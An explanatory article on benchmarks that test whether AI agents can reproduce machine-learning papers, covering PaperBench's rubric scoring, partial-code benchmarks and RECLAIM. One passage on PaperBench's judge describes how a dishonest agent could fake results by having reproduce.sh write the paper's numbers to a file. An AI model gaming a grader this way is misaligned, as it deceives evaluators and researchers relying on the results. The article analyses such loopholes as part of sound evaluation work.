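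A sensible agent tries the whole program on a handful of examples before starting the full experiments. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the data load, the model fits into the graphics processor's memory and the program saves its results. A mistake found during the full experiments wastes much more time, because their running time counts towards the agent's 12 hours. With a single graphics processor there may not be time to run everything, so the agent also has to decide which experiments to run in full, shorten or skip.

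To meet the second quoted requirement, the full run must have tested the version without the frequency prior on every combination of model, data set and training method in one of the paper's results tables, and recorded an F1 score for each. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method finds most of the forgotten questions and raises few false alarms. Correct code doesn't satisfy this requirement if the agent forgets to call it from reproduce.sh.

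Finally, the agent compares its results with the paper's claims. The third quoted requirement is that leaving out the frequency prior lowers the average F1 score in every setup. The agent's scores don't have to match Jin and Ren's, as in Gundersen's middle grade of reproduction. If the agent finds that leaving out the prior raises the score, it has to look for the cause without a working program to compare with its own, and the mistake may be in data it prepared several hours earlier.

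Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the main test, scored 38%, 26% and 25% in its three attempts at this paper, better than on most of the others.

### How the requirements add up to a score

Starace and colleagues score the agent against a tree of requirements called a rubric, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 38% of the paper's results. The top requirement is to reproduce the whole paper. Below it are the paper's main contributions, which they divide into smaller parts until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with the help of one of the paper's authors.

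The smallest requirements come in three types. The instructions explain them with a toy paper whose authors use a Python script to count the letter r in "strawberry" and find three. The agent meets the "code development" requirement if it writes a script that correctly counts the letter. It meets the "execution" requirement if reproduce.sh runs that script, and the "result match" requirement if the output file contains the number 3.

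Each of these requirements scores 1 or 0, with nothing in between. Every higher node in the tree gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the scores below the node, and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. Each weight reflects how important its requirement is to the paper, which may have little to do with how hard the requirement is to meet.

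Suppose the rubric for the plant-disease classifier from the beginning has two branches, the new network with a weight of 3 and the older method with a weight of 1. An agent writes correct-looking code for both and trains the new network, which labels only 79% of the photographs correctly instead of 87.4%.

| Requirement | Type | Weight within its branch | Share of the final score | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
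| The code for the new network is correct | code development | 2 | 37.5% | yes |
| The script has trained and tested the new network | execution | 1 | 18.75% | yes |
| The new network's accuracy is close to 87.4% | result match | 1 | 18.75% | no |
| The code for the older method is correct | code development | 1 | 25% | yes |

The branch for the new network scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, and the branch for the older method scores 1. The whole attempt scores (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.8125, or about 81%. If the script had crashed before the training started, the new network's branch would have scored 0.5 and the whole attempt would have scored 62.5%.

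The agent gets 81% even though the one result in this rubric is wrong. Starace and colleagues gave partial credit deliberately. If they had graded only results, an agent that wrote nearly all of the code correctly would have got the same zero as one that wrote nothing, and the scores would have shown no progress until agents became very good. However, a reader can't tell from the final score which requirements an agent met.

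The number of requirements of each type isn't a reliable guide either, because each requirement counts according to its weight. For Jin and Ren's paper, 872 of the 921 requirements concern written code. For the paper on networks that solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 concern execution.

Grading an attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. It grades one requirement at a time, given the paper, the addendum and the most relevant files from the agent's repository. To test it, they also graded attempts at five papers by hand. o3-mini's marks matched the human graders' about 83% of the time, compared with 48% for random marking. It was more reliable on results (F1 score of 0.94) than on code (0.72). Grading one attempt with o3-mini cost about $66, and they estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200.

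If the judge's mistakes are random, many cancel out over hundreds of requirements. But a consistently lenient judge would raise every score, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable. A dishonest agent might also exploit the fact that the judge, when marking a result, sees the output files, the log and reproduce.sh, but not the rest of the code. For example, reproduce.sh could start a program that writes the paper's numbers to a file. Starace and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out loopholes in their test.

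### The scores of 2025

Starace and colleagues tested six models on all 20 papers, normally with three attempts per paper. In the main test, the models used a simple scaffold called BasicAgent, which let them run commands, read files, browse the web and stop when they considered the work finished. Three also ran with a second scaffold, IterativeAgent.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
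| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

Many attempts ended long before the 12 hours were up. In the logs, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early because it concluded that it had finished the whole paper or had met a problem it couldn't solve. In early trials, some models only described how to reproduce the paper, without writing any code, and others didn't read the paper to the end. Many of those that stopped early wrote that they had been asked for a partial reproduction. They had misread the instructions, perhaps understandably, since the agent is told not to worry if it can't reproduce everything.

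IterativeAgent prevents the model from stopping early and prompts it at every turn to take only the next step. With it, o1's score nearly doubled and o3-mini's more than tripled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by five points. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have overtaken o1 again with a version of BasicAgent that couldn't stop early. Which model scored best in 2025 therefore depended on the scaffold, as it later did in CORE-Bench.

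Even the better attempts contained few finished experiments. On average, the agents' reproduce.sh scripts ran for five and a half minutes, although the testers allowed 12 hours. A script that finishes so quickly can't have done much of the training in these papers, and the agents earned most of their points for the code they wrote.

Scores also varied widely between papers and between attempts at the same paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent averaged 41% on a paper about statistical inference but only 5% on one about reinforcement learning. On the statistical inference paper, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts. A single attempt is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent can reimplement a paper, and repeating the test is expensive. A 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, before grading.

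### The comparison with PhDs

To find out how well people do, Starace and colleagues recruited eight participants who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They collected three independent attempts at each of four of the papers, matching participants to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time for up to four weeks, with the same materials as the agents and usually the same type of graphics processor. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but not the forbidden websites. After a week, the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue.

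The participants recorded their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended, so the testers could grade each attempt as it stood after a given number of hours. For comparison, o1 ran for 36 hours with IterativeAgent, and the testers graded what it had written after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours.

The model, o1, led at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but its score mostly levelled off after that. The human participants' scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1's after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%. The fourth paper is excluded because the human attempt at it ended after 24 hours. On the full set of 20 papers, giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

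The comparison favors the humans in that their score comes from the best of three attempts at each paper, while the model's is an average. They also had 12 more hours, though o1 had made so little use of the previous 24 that it would probably have gained little. With only eight people and three papers, the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The change over time is more convincing, partly because Wijk and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 on other research-engineering tasks, where agents started faster than human experts and then fell behind.

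Human experts working on papers that suited them, with help from AI assistants, met less than half of the weighted requirements in 48 hours, or about a week of full-time work. The scores of 21% and 26% in 2025 were much closer to that result than to a complete reproduction.

### Newer scores on altered tests

Several groups have used PaperBench since, usually with changes that make their scores hard to compare with the originals. Starace and colleagues themselves published a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. o1 scored 43.4% on it with IterativeAgent. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of Code-Dev's papers and stopped BasicAgent and IterativeAgent after one hour because the original tests had shown little improvement after that.

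OpenAI included PaperBench in its tests of whether new models could do the work of an AI researcher. For GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, OpenAI used the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of external data and didn't let the model browse the web. The browsing ban removes the most obvious route to the authors' repository, but also the agent's access to documentation and other papers. GPT-5.2-Codex did better on this set than any earlier OpenAI model.

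That was one of the last times OpenAI reported PaperBench results for a new model. OpenAI left PaperBench off its list of research tests for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and for GPT-5.4 in March. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a new set of tests, again without PaperBench, to cover more realistic tasks from beginning to end. OpenAI explained that models were nearing the maximum score on one older test and that another contained problems they couldn't solve under test conditions, but neither was PaperBench.

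The highest scores come from Qwen, a Chinese developer of language models, which published results for five models in August 2026. Qwen used the code-only version with BasicAgent, allowed up to 12 hours per attempt and averaged three attempts. It used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge instead of o3-mini.

| Model | Score on the code-only version |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
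| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |

The following table shows how much the test itself has changed.

| Test | Papers | What the judge grades | Scaffold and limits | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, main test | 20 | code, execution and results | BasicAgent, 12 hours | o3-mini |
| *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | a smaller selection | code only | BasicAgent and IterativeAgent, 1 hour | o3-mini |
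| OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | 10 | code, execution and results | no web browsing | not given |
| Qwen | not given | code only | BasicAgent, 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The 21% and 93% scores, recorded sixteen months apart, are not directly comparable because the 21% includes points for running the code and matching the results. o1's 43.4% is a better starting point, though it comes from a different scaffold and judge. Some of the rise since then may be due to the new judge, but agents have clearly become much better at writing this kind of code. Qwen3.8-Max scored 28 points more than its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, in the same comparison. Its leads of 2.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 points over Claude Fable 5 are much less informative, especially because Qwen tested its own model.

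A score of 93% on this version means a language model read the agent's code and judged nearly all of the required parts, by weight, to be correct. The score doesn't measure whether the code would run on a clean machine or how many of the papers' results it would reproduce.

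## What happens when only part of the code is withheld?

In a partial-code task, testers remove parts of the authors' working repository, and the agent has to restore them from the paper. By removing a little more each time, testers can measure how the missing code affects the agent's performance. Even when a single function (a named piece of a program that does one job) was missing, the best models in two 2025 tests restored it correctly only about 40% of the time.

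### Taking a training script apart

Suppose the plant-disease repository contains separate scripts for loading the photographs, training the network and testing it, along with a settings file. The training photographs show more healthy leaves than diseased ones, so the authors give mistakes on healthy leaves half the weight of mistakes on diseased ones. They do this in the loss function, which compares the network's predictions with the correct labels and returns a number, the loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss.

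The testers first delete the body of the loss function and leave its name, leaf_loss. The agent can still learn a lot from the rest of the code. The script calls the function with two variables, "scores" and "labels". By tracing them back through the script, the agent can work out that "scores" is a tensor (a grid of numbers) with a row for each of the 64 photographs in a batch and a column for each of the two classes. The loading script shows that a label of 1 means "diseased". The line after the function call requires a single number, so the function must combine 64 losses into one. The settings file also contains the entry "healthy_weight: 0.5".

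The agent still has to decide how to average. In a smaller batch of three healthy leaves with a loss of 0.2 each and one diseased leaf with a loss of 1.0, the weighted sum is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) + 1 × 1.0 = 1.3. Dividing by the number of photographs gives 0.325, while dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.5, gives 0.52. If the paper mentions only "a weighted loss", either is a reasonable reading, and both versions run without an error. Testers who compare the function's output with the original's will reject one of them. But a larger loss mainly makes the network change in larger steps, so testers who train the network and look only at its final accuracy may well accept both.

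Next, the testers also delete the training loop, which repeatedly takes a batch of photographs, calculates the loss and adjusts the network. That removes the line that used leaf_loss, and with it the agent's best clues to the first missing function. The agent can still see that the loading script delivers colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, in batches of 64. The settings file gives the size of each adjustment, a limit of 40 passes through the photographs, and the entry "patience: 5". From that entry, an experienced programmer would guess that training stopped after five passes without improvement, even if the paper never mentions it. The testing script opens a file named best.pt, which suggests that the loop has to save the best version of the network, not just the last, but the agent doesn't know whether "best" means the lowest loss or the highest accuracy.

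*Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) points out that details like these often appear only in the code because papers have page limits. The code may also differ from the paper's description. If the paper mentions 30 passes and the settings file allows 40, an agent that has the file can at least notice the conflict.

Finally, the testers remove the whole repository, leaving the agent with the paper and the photographs. The agent no longer has the image size, batch size, patience setting or hint about best.pt, unless the paper gives them. It must also write the network, the loading script and the testing script, and can make mistakes in any of them.

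When most of the authors' code is in place, the agent's function has to fit it exactly. Writing all the code is easier in this respect, because the agent's pieces only have to fit one another. The agent can use 1 for "healthy", give the loss function different inputs and save the network under any name.

### Removing one to five functions

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark meant to cover the range between rerunning and reimplementing. It uses 85 functions that matter to the experiments, chosen from the working repositories of four papers. Each task removes one to five of them. The agent gets the paper, the rest of the code and the command that starts the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment in an isolated environment and get within 5% of the right result.

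A 5% margin around the leaf classifier's 87.4% would accept any result from about 83.0% to 91.8%, so either way of averaging the loss would probably pass. The check therefore allows differences in details that hardly affect the result, but it requires the restored functions to work together in a real experiment.

If Kim and colleagues removed no functions, AutoExperiment would be closer to CORE-Bench's medium level than to its hard level. Installing old libraries is a small part of AutoExperiment, so the benchmark mostly measures how much harder the missing code makes the task.

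The agents' success rate fell rapidly as Kim and colleagues removed more functions. Simple arithmetic accounts for part of such a fall, because one bad function can spoil the whole experiment. If an agent restores any single function correctly with probability p, and its successes are independent, its chance of restoring all n functions is

pⁿ

An agent that restores one function 60% of the time would restore two 36% of the time and five only 8% of the time, if each function stayed as hard to restore as before. An agent that restores one 95% of the time would still restore five 77% of the time. We should therefore expect a mediocre agent's success rate to fall rapidly as more functions are removed. Only a steeper fall than this would show that missing functions make one another harder to restore, as the missing training loop did for the loss function.

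Kim and colleagues also compared fixed scaffolds, which take the model through predetermined steps, with dynamic ones, which let it decide what to do next, so that it can run its code, read the error message and try again. The dynamic agents could outperform the fixed ones, because running the code exposes mistakes that make it crash. If the leaf classifier's loss function returns 64 numbers instead of one, for example, the program crashes, and an agent that can run it will quickly find the mistake. Running the program is much less help when the agent has divided by the wrong total, because nothing crashes.

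Repeated attempts helped too. Kim and colleagues found a significant gap between Pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, and Pass@5, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts. An agent that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would have a Pass@5 of 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, but only 20% if it always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the others. A large gap therefore means that agents could often write the missing code but didn't do so reliably.

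In practice, somebody has to pick out the correct attempt, and Kim and colleagues suggest work on verifiers, programs that would do this automatically. The more recent *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how hard that might be. It asked models to write functions for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to simulate physical structures, and separately to write tests for such functions. A good test had to accept the correct version and reject every faulty version the researchers had prepared. GPT-6 Astra's tests did so 82.6% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1's only 49.9%, although Fable 5.1 was slightly better at writing the functions.

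The small number of papers limits what AutoExperiment can show. Testers can make many tasks from one repository, since 20 removable functions give 190 pairs and 15,504 sets of five. But those tasks all share the same data, libraries and programmers' habits. An agent that understands one of the four repositories well could do well on a large part of the benchmark.

### Removing one function and testing it separately

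Running a whole experiment for each attempt is slow, and it can miss a wrong function that barely changes the final number. Two other benchmarks from 2025, *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues) and *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues), avoid both problems by feeding prepared inputs to the restored function and comparing its outputs with those of the original. Both use papers on natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. A third benchmark from that year, *ResearchCodeBench* (Hua and colleagues), tests whether models can implement new ideas from machine-learning papers.

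| Benchmark | Papers | Size | What the testers remove | How they check the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoExperiment | 4 | 85 functions | one to five functions | run the experiment and compare the result |
| SciReplicate-Bench | 36 | 100 tasks | one function or method | ten test cases, all of which must match |
| LMR-BENCH | 23 | 28 tasks | one or more functions | about three test cases, all of which must pass |

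Both benchmarks with separate tests modify the published repositories. Xiang and colleagues rearranged each one so that the algorithm they wanted to remove was in its own function, and they took out all randomness so that a correct answer would always give the same output. This took about 12 hours per paper. Yan and colleagues rearranged the code in a similar way for LMR-BENCH and added comments that explain the missing function's purpose, inputs, outputs and the other code it needs. Agents therefore get a neater problem, with more guidance, than if someone had simply deleted part of an ordinary repository.

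The best score on SciReplicate-Bench was 39%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On LMR-BENCH, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini tied for the best score, with 12 of the 28 tasks correct (42.9%). These scores are old. On the 17 finite-element tasks, late-2026 models wrote a correct function in 54% to 87% of attempts, without being able to run and repair it. Engineering code differs from code for language research, so we can't assume the same percentages would apply there, but 40% is surely a poor guide to how often current models can write one missing function correctly.

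Agents did worse than plain language models on LMR-BENCH. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each solved 12 tasks as plain models, but only 9 and 10 with OpenHands, a general scaffold for programming. This seems to contradict what Kim and colleagues found about interaction, but the two studies made different comparisons. Yan and colleagues gave the plain models the text of the paper, the file with the gap and the relevant snippets from other files. The agents got a folder and had to find those snippets themselves. Of the errors in the agents' failures, 13.8% came from not finding or using code in other files. An agent might rewrite a helper function that already existed. The difference of two or three tasks is also small enough to be partly luck.

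A larger share of the errors, 43.1%, occurred because agents didn't fully understand the problem. An agent would grasp the general idea, such as applying an attention mechanism, but leave out a detail that the paper only implied, such as the order of the steps or when to stop. Some agents had trouble earlier, because the software that extracted text from the PDF had lost symbols from the formulas.

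Passing a few test cases doesn't prove that a function is right. GPT-4o without a scaffold passed the tests on 11 tasks of LMR-BENCH, but human reviewers considered its code completely correct on only 7. Yan and colleagues found that the reviewers also made mistakes, sometimes accepting plausible code whose output was wrong. A language model used as a judge was stricter. When it and the reviewers flatly disagreed, the model had nearly always rejected code that the reviewers accepted, often because the code looked different from the original.

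Sometimes an agent can't restore the function because the paper leaves out necessary information. Xiang and colleagues compared every description with the original code and listed what was missing or different. Missing details were much more common than contradictions. They included settings such as the batch size, safeguards against dividing by zero, the way the authors split their data, and the rule for stopping early. Xiang and colleagues then gave these lists to three models and ran the test again. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%, while the scores of GPT-4o mini and o3-mini rose by only four or five points. So many of DeepSeek-V3's failures came from gaps and inconsistencies in the descriptions, but the two weaker models mostly failed even with the lists.

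### The same tasks with and without the repository

Xiang and colleagues also varied access to the code on the same 100 tasks. In the most restricted condition, a model saw only the description of the algorithm and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output). A second condition also let the model search the paper and the works it cites, a third let it search the repository instead, and a fourth allowed both.

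| Model | Description only | With paper search | With code tools | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 5% | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 2% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 4% | 22% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 7% | 7% | 16% | 16% |

Every model did far better with the code tools. Searching the paper made little difference without them, though it added another seven points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score when the model also had the code tools.

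Access to the authors' code explains only part of the fivefold improvement. The code tools also included web search and a way to run the program, so some of the improvement came from finding and repairing errors. About 80% of the programs written without the tools had what Xiang and colleagues call syntax errors, compared with 29% of those written with them. More importantly, the comparison doesn't measure how much the code would help an agent reimplementing a paper from scratch. A model that couldn't see the repository still had to write a function that would work inside it, so it had to guess the names of helper functions and the format of the data, which an agent that writes the whole program can choose for itself. With the code tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 77% of the functions and variables it needed from the same file, compared with 9% without them.

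The models often got the algorithm broadly right from the description alone. Xiang and colleagues represented each solution as a graph of its steps and measured how much of the original's graph it matched. The average was 0.73 with only the description and rose by just 0.06 with both kinds of search. The measure is rough because they used GPT-4o to match the steps, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. The repository mainly helped the models turn the algorithm into code that worked with the authors' program.

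An agent also has to read the repository to benefit from having access to it. The non-reasoning models, which answer without thinking at length first, opened files about 210 times on average over the whole benchmark, while the three versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so about 25 times. The non-reasoning models gained 21 percentage points from the tools, and the reasoning models gained 13. Xiang and colleagues say the reasoning models were overthinking, by which they mean trying to deduce what they could have looked up.

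*ReproBAIT* (2026) comes closer to comparing a rerun with a complete reimplementation of the same work. Agents with restricted internet access have to rebuild AI tools for biology from either the abstract or the full paper and its supplements. Where the original training code is public, the testers run it under the same conditions for comparison. This can show how much of an agent's shortfall comes from writing its own code and how much would remain even with the original code. Because the testers run that code themselves, the design doesn't measure how well the same agent would do if it had the repository.

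Other tests leave much of the code in place and withhold the paper's ideas. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) keeps the data, the evaluation code and the older methods from five papers' repositories but removes the new method. The agent has to invent its own and try to beat the older ones. An agent with GPT-5 beat them in only 1 of 15 evaluations. *EXP-Bench* (Kon and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a research question, starter code and an outline of the method, but not the paper. Agents scored 20% to 35% on separate aspects such as the design or the code, but produced a complete experiment that ran correctly only 0.5% of the time. These low scores show that an agent can have most of a working repository and still be far from a finished experiment. They don't show how useful the paper alone is, because these tasks are harder than restoring a function from its description.

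### Does the difficulty jump when the last code goes?

AutoExperiment removes at most five functions. With five missing, an agent can still read the settings file, see the format of the data and use the authors' testing script. An agent with only the paper has none of these, so extending AutoExperiment's curve in a straight line wouldn't predict that agent's performance.

There is good reason to expect the task to become much harder once all of the authors' code is withheld. While most of that code remains, a strange result almost certainly comes from the agent's own function, but once it is gone, the mistake could be anywhere. But the agent also no longer has to fit its code to somebody else's, which was a large part of the difficulty in SciReplicate-Bench. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger.

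The best available evidence comes from *RECLAIM*, by Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, which uses 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. *RECLAIM* sorts the papers by what their authors released and doesn't remove anything. For some papers, the agent gets the code, the data and the trained model's weights (the numbers the network learned in training). For others, the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model with the authors' code. For the rest, the data are public but there is no code, so the agent has to write its own. In every case, the agent has to reproduce one particular result from the paper within a stated tolerance.

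DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents, had these results:

| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 4 (12%) |

Withholding the weights affected the agents differently from withholding the code. For the other three agents, success rates with and without the weights differed by less than ten percentage points. All four did worst without the code. Together, they succeeded in 60 of 268 attempts with the authors' code (22%) and 13 of 132 without it (10%).

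That looks more like a drop at the end than a steady decline, but each row of the table contains different papers. Authors who publish no code may write less complete descriptions. The agents may also have seen some of the published code during training, which would raise their scores only on papers with code. Either effect would make missing code seem to matter more than it does. Each agent had only one attempt per paper, and the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 27% and 12% is five papers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger agents might show a different pattern.

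The records of the failed attempts support the idea that agents are hindered by not having a working program to compare with. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of a method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of these, 38 were on papers without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked it against a number in the paper before running the full experiment. For the leaf classifier, an agent could first rebuild the older method and see whether it gets close to the published 81.0%. If it does, the loading and testing scripts are probably sound, and the agent has some of the help the authors' code would have given.

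## Which skills does each kind of task call on?

Rerunning a paper's code mainly requires an agent to understand and repair a program someone else wrote, while reimplementing a paper mainly requires it to work out what the program should do and then write it. Both tasks involve installing software, running experiments and checking the results, though these steps can be quite different in each.

| Skill | Rerunning task | Reimplementation task |
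|---|---|---|
| Understanding unfamiliar code | essential | mostly limited to the libraries the agent uses |
| Repairing an environment | often a major obstacle, because old code needs old libraries | easier, because the agent chooses the libraries |
| Extracting values from output | essential, and harder when there are many output files | necessary, but the agent decides what its program saves |
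| Interpreting prose and equations | enough to identify the requested result | essential |
| Filling in unstated details | rarely necessary, because the code contains most of them | essential |
| Designing a program | only if the agent replaces a broken part | essential |
| Debugging without a working version | only if the authors' code never worked | essential |
| Budgeting time and compute | minor for short programs, important if the agent must train a model | essential |

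### Working with somebody else's program

To rerun an experiment, an agent has to find the parts of the repository that produce the requested result, and doing this well can save a lot of repair work. One CORE-Bench task asks about a figure on the sharing of political news, and the repository uses an R package, bsts, that was not installed. Nadgir and colleagues describe attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 with two scaffolds. With Claude Code, it traced the figure to two scripts, ran them and calculated the group averages without drawing the plot. With OpenCode, it tried to compile a bsts dependency that the task didn't require, and ran out of time.

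When the agent does need a missing package, it has to repair the environment. *HerAgent* (2026), which presents a tool for setting up software projects, classifies the reasons setup fails. Incomplete dependencies accounted for 45.6% of the failures, conflicts between dependencies for 17.5%, and missing system software for 6.3%. In a project called Auralis, the Python package sounddevice was installed but failed to load because the machine lacked a separate audio library that the package needs. The projects include general software such as the data analysis library pandas, so the percentages may be different for research code.

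Two large studies show how often researchers' and programmers' code fails when nobody repairs it. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) examined notebooks from GitHub. A Jupyter notebook combines code, text and results, and its user can run the pieces of code in any order. According to *1.4 Million Jupyter Notebooks* (2021), a blog post about the study, only 24.1% of the notebooks ran and only 4% gave the same results. Common causes of failure were missing dependencies, inaccessible data and hidden state, which means that a notebook relies on something its author ran earlier, perhaps in code since deleted.

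Trisovic and colleagues ran a similar test on R code from Harvard Dataverse, an online archive for research data. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2021), they report that 1,472 of 3,695 files (about 40%) ran. They had tried three versions of R and cleaned up the code with a simple program, which improved the success rate by about 10%. Code from journals that review and verify it had the highest success rate. A file counted as a success if it ran, whether or not it gave the published results.

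An agent can do more than these automatic procedures, because it can read an error message and look for the cause. Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce results with and without an agent. The participants found the agent useful for setting up the environment in all 25 sessions and for running code in 23. On the papers it completed alone, the agent at least partly overcame 112 of the 114 obstacles it met. People working without AI overcame 49 of 60, but this comparison is biased towards the agent because it excludes the papers on which the agent needed help.

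An agent that reimplements a paper has to install software too, but it can choose recent libraries that work together and can often replace one that won't install. An agent rerunning the authors' code can't replace libraries so freely, because the program may then behave differently. In *RECLAIM*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed packages that had no prebuilt version for the test machines' processors. On one paper, it built the missing package from source code and succeeded. On another, it replaced the package with its own version without checking that the two gave the same answers, so the grader disqualified the attempt.

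Extracting the right value is also a different task when someone else designed the output. An agent that writes a new program can make it save the number as text, but one that runs the authors' code may end up reading it from a figure. Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 read an image of a figure in 62% of its attempts with CORE-Agent but only 3% with Claude Code. Across their tests, agents that read a figure passed 93% of the time when the authors' code had run cleanly, and 47% of the time when they had abandoned that code and turned to a figure as a fallback.

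A repository can also contain several models or data sets, and the agent may measure the wrong one. In *RECLAIM*, this was the main failure in 18 of 136 attempts with the authors' code, data and trained weights, and in 9 of 132 attempts where the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model. The authors' material can itself be confusing. For seven papers, the description or settings file released with a model gives a different setting from the paper.

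### Turning a paper into a program

Without the authors' code, the agent has to learn from the paper which experiment to run and how. *RECLAIM* classifies 24 of the 132 attempts (18%) on papers without code as having run the wrong experiment, compared with 22 of 268 (8%) on papers with code. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact counts are uncertain. The difference makes sense, though, because the authors' scripts specify the data, the model and the order of the steps, and an agent can follow them even if it misunderstands an equation.

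The original paper also leaves many choices open, including random seeds and plotting rules. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, describe a procedure in which the agent treats each missing detail as a hypothesis. The agent records its choice, runs the experiment and compares the result with the original paper's claim.

For the leaf classifier, the agent might guess that the authors cropped each photograph around its centre. If the accuracy comes out at 80% instead of 87.4%, the agent can try another crop, but the first one may have been right and the mistake elsewhere in the program. If the agent keeps changing settings until the number matches, it may end up with two mistakes that cancel out.

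Hans and Bilionis tested the procedure on four papers, with three attempts at each. The agents matched all 158 results they had listed. But the agents themselves chose which results to list and what counted as a match, so this isn't a success rate like those of *RECLAIM* or PaperBench. Three of the papers also date from 2016 and 2017, so the models may have learned from code that other people have since published for the same methods. The experiment shows that agents can fill the gaps in some papers, but not how often they could do so with an unfamiliar method.

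The best evidence from people is Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), which covers attempts to reproduce 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017. The attempts didn't use any released code, so differences between the code and the paper couldn't influence the result. Raff also recorded features of each paper to see which features were associated with success.

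Reproduction attempts succeeded far more often when the authors helped than when they didn't reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar improvement when the original authors took part. This may be because machine learning authors can often supply a missing setting that makes the program work.

To make a complete program, the agent has to know what each part should do and also decide how the parts exchange data, where the settings belong and how one command can start every experiment. *Paper2Code* (2025), which presents a system that turns papers into repositories, describes making a whole repository run at the first attempt as extremely challenging even for humans. When its researchers tried to run the generated code for five papers, they corrected failures by hand and adapted the input data where necessary. An agent that has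 only the paper needs to do that work itself.

### Finding mistakes and spending time

A wrong result is much harder to explain when no working version of the program has ever existed. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible causes. The agent may have misread the paper, prepared the data badly, built the wrong model or chosen the wrong training settings. The machine's setup may also be faulty, or several of these problems may occur at once. In CORE-Bench, by contrast, the testers have already run the authors' code successfully, so an agent can start by looking for differences between its environment and the testers'.

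A trial run on a few examples catches only some mistakes. The system in *AutoReproduce* (2025) tested its code on small samples of data, and more of the code ran as a result. But in *RECLAIM*, such trials were only slightly more common among successful attempts (45 of 73) than among failed ones (148 of 299). This is plausible because a short trial catches a missing file or a tensor of the wrong shape, but can miss a misread formula if the program still runs without errors.

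Chen and colleagues also found that checking mattered more than running many experiments. In their system, AiScientist, several agents share files containing their plans, decisions and test results. In its better attempts at PaperBench papers, the system used more steps for validation and fewer for experiments than in its worse ones. Removing the shared files lowered its average score by 6.4 points. During a long reimplementation, a written record lets an agent go back and question an assumption it made hours earlier.

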